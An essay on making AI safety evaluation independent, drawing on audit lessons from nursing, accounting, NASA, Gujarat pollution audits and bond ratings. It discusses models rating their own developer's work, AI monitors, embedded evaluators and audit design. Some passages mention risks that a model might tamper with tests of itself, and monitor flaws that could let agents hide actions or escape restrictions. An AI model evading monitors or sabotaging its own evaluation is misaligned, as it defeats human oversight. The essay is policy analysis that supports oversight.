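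Reviewers can also lose their independence by talking to each other too early. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at a children's hospital give about 5,000 doses of medicine. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check most of the doses, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had told the second something that could influence the check, such as the answer she had reached. The required double checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. AI companies could avoid this problem by hiding the first evaluator's score from the second until the second has submitted her own.

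### Accounting controls and NASA's technical authority

American law has required public companies to report serious weaknesses in their financial controls since the early 2000s, so researchers can compare companies with and without them. A lack of separation between duties is one common weakness. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) studied 705 companies that had reported weaknesses and found that these companies' accounts contained less reliable estimates of money they expected to receive or pay. This was true where the weakness affected the whole company, but not where it concerned a single account that an auditor could check directly.

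Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that companies with weak controls made larger accounting errors in both directions. Managers trying to flatter their results would have erred mostly in one direction, so the weaknesses seem to have produced more noise than bias. The accounts became more reliable after auditors confirmed that a company had fixed its controls. This is fairly good evidence that controls help, but separation of duties was only one of many controls involved, and companies that fixed their controls may have hired better accountants at the same time.

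AI companies may be especially likely to have such weaknesses. In related research, Doyle and colleagues found weak controls more often in young, complex and fast-growing companies.

NASA separated technical approval from project management after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. The accident investigation board found that the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive technical requirements.

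NASA had created a new safety office after losing the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but much of the agency's safety work still relied on money from the programmes it was supposed to oversee. The investigators therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly from headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive a technical requirement. NASA put a version of this in place and later revised it.

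In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam could still break off. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Their objections went on the record, but they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely, though that does not show who was right. The new arrangement let senior specialists object openly without giving them a veto.

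The shuttles flew 22 missions after *Columbia* and never lost another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 missions. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already:

(111/113)²² ≈ 68%

NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so nobody could credit the reorganisation alone for the safe flights that followed, even if they had been much less likely to happen by chance.

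At AI companies, executives responsible for revenue can also accept safety risks, an arrangement similar to the one NASA rejected. An AI company could copy NASA by requiring a technical officer, appointed and paid by the board, to approve any exception to a danger threshold. The chief executive could still appeal to the board, but she would have to explain why she disagreed.

### Models that rate their own developer's work

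AI companies increasingly use their own models for work that staff once did, including assessing those models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its research and development its Claude models do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages. Claude investigated how staff had done each task and how much AI had contributed. A separate Claude evaluator then rated the task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

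Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task under human supervision. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

Using a second copy of a model as the evaluator provides little independence. The second copy will not have the first's conclusions unless someone supplies them, but it has the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, which any further copies would share. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models tended to rate their own writing more highly than other writing that people considered equally good. The models they tested are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

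If the evaluator wrongly promoted one in ten collaborative tasks to the level where Claude leads, the true figure would be about 19% instead of 26%. The rise since February would still be large, and if Anthropic used the same evaluator for both months, a constant bias would affect the trend less than the figure for either month. It also isn't obvious which result Anthropic would prefer, because a high figure makes Claude look useful to customers but makes the company look closer to a dangerous speed of progress.

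Human researchers could check the index by rating a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. A rival company's model could rate them too, though it might share some of Claude's errors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has already examined the company's pace using other evidence.

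Using a model to help test its own safety creates a more serious conflict. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that staff short of time had used the model to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. It recognised that a model with bad aims could interfere with the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic did not report any such interference. Testers could rule it out more easily by using an older model that they trust more.

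Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its AI agents. One system checks actions before they happen, and another reviews them afterwards. According to IT之家, the second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read only about 50 of them. Staff couldn't read them all, but reading a few hundred transcripts chosen at random, including some the system had not flagged, would let them find what it misses.

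### What separation costs

Separate testing takes time, and faster building makes the delay more noticeable. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a project needs 80 hours to build and 20 to check. If AI cuts the building to eight hours, the project takes 28 hours and checking grows from 20% to 71% of the total. A manager looking for more speed would have a strong reason to cut the checks or hand them to the AI.

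Testers who work separately from the builders also know less about the system, so they may not uncover everything it can do. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, the only team to fail was the one with the least access. In their 2011 guidance, the regulators recognised this problem and allowed a bank's developers to do some validation work, as long as someone independent reviewed it critically.

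The same compromise would suit AI companies. Builders could help testers set up a model and get the best performance from it, but they should not choose the final test questions, score ambiguous transcripts or decide when testing ends. Staff could also move between building and testing every few years to spread knowledge. A tester who expects to rejoin the builders may hesitate to annoy them, but the company could make that less likely by letting the head of testing decide the tester's pay and next position.

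## External audit and embedded evaluators

The people who build, test and approve a model within a company all have the same employer, however the work is divided. In an external audit, an outside body examines a developer's systems, claims or practices and reports its conclusion. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company, with access meant to be close to an employee's. Outsiders should have no stake in a launch, but in most industries the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor may be as reluctant as an employee to report bad news.

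### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to have their emissions audited annually, and the plants hired the auditors themselves. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory, so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

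*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

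Towards the end, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Accurate measurements would not bunch like that, so many of the auditors must have been making up figures that were low enough to be legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

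The table covers all eight pollutants. The figures for the new system and the bottom row follow from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| "Within the limit" reports that were false | At least 34% | At least 8% |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned, so the result can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system.

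About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings account for part of it, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap them. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants responded most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off as a penalty.

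The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so its effects can't be traced to any one part. The bonuses for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when they began, while reports in the old system stayed flat. But the bonuses began for every auditor in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

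These results are more hopeful than the laboratory experiments on auditors and advisers, in which people on a flat fee still favoured their clients. This may be because an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, and can stop once lying no longer pays. An AI evaluator who reads an ambiguous transcript generously may be sincere, so a change in incentives might affect her less. Even in Gujarat, some misreporting continued. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of plants just under the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers put 14% there.

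### Bond ratings and who pays for them

Bond ratings are closer to AI evaluation because a rating is a judgement rather than a measurement. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978.

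Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, and the gap disappeared. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies, so it cannot explain the rise. Ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. The higher ratings saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

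A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, and the study cannot show whether Standard & Poor's had previously been too harsh. Investors who pay for ratings have interests too. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold extra capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn more without breaking the rules.

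The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends charging issuers for ratings. It argues that the practice produces a less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even in the disrupted mortgage markets of 2008 and 2009, securities with lower ratings defaulted more often. That shows the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. But an agency could rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too generously, just as an evaluator could correctly rank five AI models by danger and wrongly pass all five.

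If these findings carry over, having customers or investors pay for AI audits would replace one conflict of interest with another. Paying auditors from a common pool run by someone with no stake in the result, as in Gujarat, seems better. An effect of a fifth of a rating category is too small to turn a terrible bond into an excellent one, but it could decide close cases such as disputed danger thresholds.

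### Proposed standards for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audits of the most advanced AI developers cover the whole company, because a test of one model can miss a danger that arises elsewhere. Auditors would examine the company's security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, they need more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so a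 company that wanted to mislead its auditors today might succeed, even if the auditors were honest and did everything the best current practice requires.

To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before joining a company they had audited. People moving from companies to auditors would also have to wait. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A ban on lead auditors owning shares in the developer would fit well with these rules and be easier to enforce than a rule about attitudes.

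Other proposals deal with the audit itself. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they change, which is sensible for a product that can change within days.

The paper has nearly 50 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations evaluate AI systems and could gain work if auditing became standard. Their experience makes the proposals more practical, but their interest in the outcome is a reason for a separate body to check the auditors, as the paper recommends. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a narrower standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations.

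### Who pays the evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that all leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 18 September Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

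On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that an evaluator should not belong or answer to an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept any reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and to help businesses adopt the model, according to Anthropic (2025). It also sells a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that earlier in 2026 Accenture projected that its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double in the coming year. An Accenture evaluator who found that Claude was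 dangerous would be criticising something her colleagues sell. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can offer the companies they audit, partly because of conflicts like this one.

Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's work directly. It says the work is too urgent to wait, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It plans to bring in other evaluators. They would provide a check on Accenture only if some of them examined the same models and questions, so that their findings could be compared.

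METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed having it join the embedded evaluation at its own expense. Critics still accuse it of a conflict of interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR's reply about funding addresses the concern about money but not the one about personal ties. Such ties do not show that any particular finding was wrong. The fairest way to settle the matter would be for people without those ties to repeat some of METR's work on Anthropic and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

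Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is in a more awkward position. OpenAI chose it in November as one of four embedded assessors. OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal suggests that money is not its main motive. But OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an audit.

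### What evaluators get to see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a fairly light form of outside scrutiny. METR read unredacted drafts and published its disagreements. Such a review can expose weak arguments, but reviewers who start from a company's own report may miss problems the company left out.

Embedded evaluators can inspect a company's systems directly. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, though only with an escort and on OpenAI's own devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and another could have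 let OpenAI's programming agents escape their restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Still, two outsiders found serious faults in three weeks in a system OpenAI had strong reasons to get right. This is the best direct evidence so far that embedded access at an AI company is useful. The evidence would be stronger if someone had recorded which faults OpenAI's own staff were already close to finding.

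The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in had less time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit were first given two days on site, and eventually had six, Mother Jones reports. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which by their own account have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the inquiry's report and Greenblatt's post are the source of these criticisms.)

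The investigators were honest to admit this, and they might otherwise have had to leave most of the records unread. But readers cannot tell how much of the inquiry's account might be wrong. Investigators could help by comparing a random sample of the agents' summaries with the original records. If 10 of 100 summaries had serious errors, they could report an error rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. They should also avoid using models from the company under investigation, because those models may share the agents' blind spots.

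### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first longer agreements with embedded assessors. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's account of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; needs approval to interview staff |
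| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second study not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These are useful questions, and OpenAI has chosen some capable people to answer them. Apollo's team of six will test four specific claims, such as the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. Such claims are easier to prove wrong than a general assurance of safety. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

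However, the assessors have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also believed that only two of the four could really talk to employees. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed study is smaller than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

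OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second study in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful, because evaluators who work inside several AI companies could carry secrets from one to another. That is a good reason to require locked rooms and company laptops, but a weaker reason to withhold safety discussions, which evaluators could read on those same laptops.

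Those discussions may contain the most important evidence. An assessor who could search the staff's messages might have discovered, possibly before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI's teams had failed to pass on what they knew about the agents' message board. An assessor could not have discovered this from models and test results alone.

### Interviews and publication

Apollo can interview staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance and can ask to speak to others. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who has not been approved and thinks her manager is ignoring a danger therefore cannot discuss it with them in detail without OpenAI knowing. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The employees with the most to tell may be ones OpenAI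 would not think to approve in advance.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but Apollo may still say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

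These terms are better than those of some earlier evaluations. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. After the monitoring study in summer 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. CNA reports that they expect more openness next time.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, since publishing one too early would help attackers. But delaying a finding about whether a model is safe to release could keep the public from learning about it until after the launch. A deadline agreed in advance would reduce that risk, with a shorter one for findings that would not help attackers.

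### The three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with an outside organisation. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, has said that during his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. After OpenAI announced the November agreements, all three researchers criticised them as a retreat from that promise and said the terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted.

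Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule about confidential information, and OpenAI may also be giving assessors too little access. People who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly, but the researchers are right about how the published terms compare with Altman's promise, which anyone can check.

The dismissals could affect later audits, whatever the reason for them. An employee on OpenAI's approved list now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders. If she is unsure what she may share, it is safest to say very little. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

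### What the law requires

Some of these arrangements may become compulsory, but governments have taken different approaches. Illinois's SB 315 is the most direct, requiring large developers to have independent audits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state license private organisations to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. California's AB 1405, in its original form, would make auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

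Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable because the field is so small, but a company could also trigger it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. Signing the code is voluntary but is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines.

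The White House accord's call for an external auditor is not enforceable in court, but it may have had some effect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI wrote that its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds it worrying that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's stronger promise.

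### False comfort

A bad audit can be worse than none if people trust it. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that private auditors competing for developers' business would do the minimum the government required, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade bundles of loans, and a bank that didn't like one agency's rating could go to another. By Scholl's account, government approval of the agencies did little good, because a strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for inaccurate ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

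Scholl adds that lenient AI auditors may not lose business either. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because she could be inside during a fire. But a customer paying for access to an AI model may prefer a lenient auditor and more features, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

The Gujarat results support much of this argument. Under the old system, at least a third of the readings that auditors reported as legal were not. The regulator had come to expect this and barely looked at the reports. The public may be less sceptical about AI. People who hear that four independent organisations have assessed OpenAI could easily believe that someone has checked whether the company keeps its safety promises.

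But the same experiment is also the best reply to Scholl, because it made private auditors much more honest without replacing them with government inspectors. Scholl objects that random assignment, which the experiment used, would remove the competition that is supposed to encourage better ways of testing AI. Gujarat's auditors could still earn more by being accurate, however, so they had something to compete over besides price and leniency. It is uncertain whether rewarding accuracy would also encourage new methods, since measuring pollution needed none.

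His criticism applies less well to the monitoring study at OpenAI, where the evaluators were nonprofits and found real faults. An audit that leads a company to fix something has some value even if it reassures the public too much. To limit false reassurance, auditors could state at the top of each report what they did not examine, and companies could stop describing a study of one training run as an assessment of their safety.

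### Adapting the Gujarat design

The first change would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI selected all four of its assessors, agreed a different scope with each and, in many cases, must approve individual team members. In Gujarat's system, a public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random for each audit. The draw would have to take place within each speciality, because the list would be short and a specialist in the inner workings of models could not easily replace a specialist in cybersecurity. A developer could object to an evaluator for reasons set out in advance, such as a close tie to a rival.

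The money would come from a pool funded by every large developer, as Anthropic says it would eventually prefer. Fees would have to cover the full cost of careful work. The researchers in Gujarat paid nearly twice the usual price for an audit because the usual price was too low to cover honest measurements. Large developers can probably afford something similar, since Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture.

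The public body would also have to set the scope of the audit. Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed set of pollutants, and the plant could not negotiate to have one left out. For AI, every developer would have to provide a minimum set of records, including a list of all the safety tests it had started and the internal messages about any decision to continue after a warning. Evaluators could still ask for more records.

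Repeat checks would be easier in one respect. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, and the engineers typically returned about ten days after the auditor, so some disagreement was inevitable. An AI company can save an exact copy of a model, which lets a second team run the same test on the same system. But there are far fewer AI companies than factories. If a second team rechecked each audit with a probability of 20%, and there were five audits a year, the chance of a year with no rechecks at all would be:

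0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

It would be better to recheck a random fifth of the work in every audit. The evaluators would then know that someone would check part of their work, but not which part.

Paying for accuracy is harder because no instrument can measure whether a model is deceptive. The public body could occasionally give evaluators a model with a fault deliberately trained into it, as Anthropic did in its hidden-objective experiment, and pay a bonus to those who found it. It would also need to include models without the fault and deduct money for false alarms, so that evaluators couldn't earn the bonus by reporting a fault in every model. A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, so a good score would not guarantee good work on a real model.

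Finally, someone would have to act on the reports. Gujarat's factories had good reason to fear an honest audit because the regulator could shut off their electricity. Nobody has comparable power under the White House accord. Published findings might still influence customers, insurers and courts, but a company expecting large profits from a release could accept the criticism.

None of this would stop evaluators from growing fond of the people they work beside. After four months in the same office, an evaluator may want the team's launch to go well, or be more affected than an outsider by the team's fear after an incident. The people who recheck her work should therefore do it elsewhere and have no contact with the team. Developers could test whether such closeness matters by giving the same saved model and records to an embedded team and a distant one, then comparing their reports.
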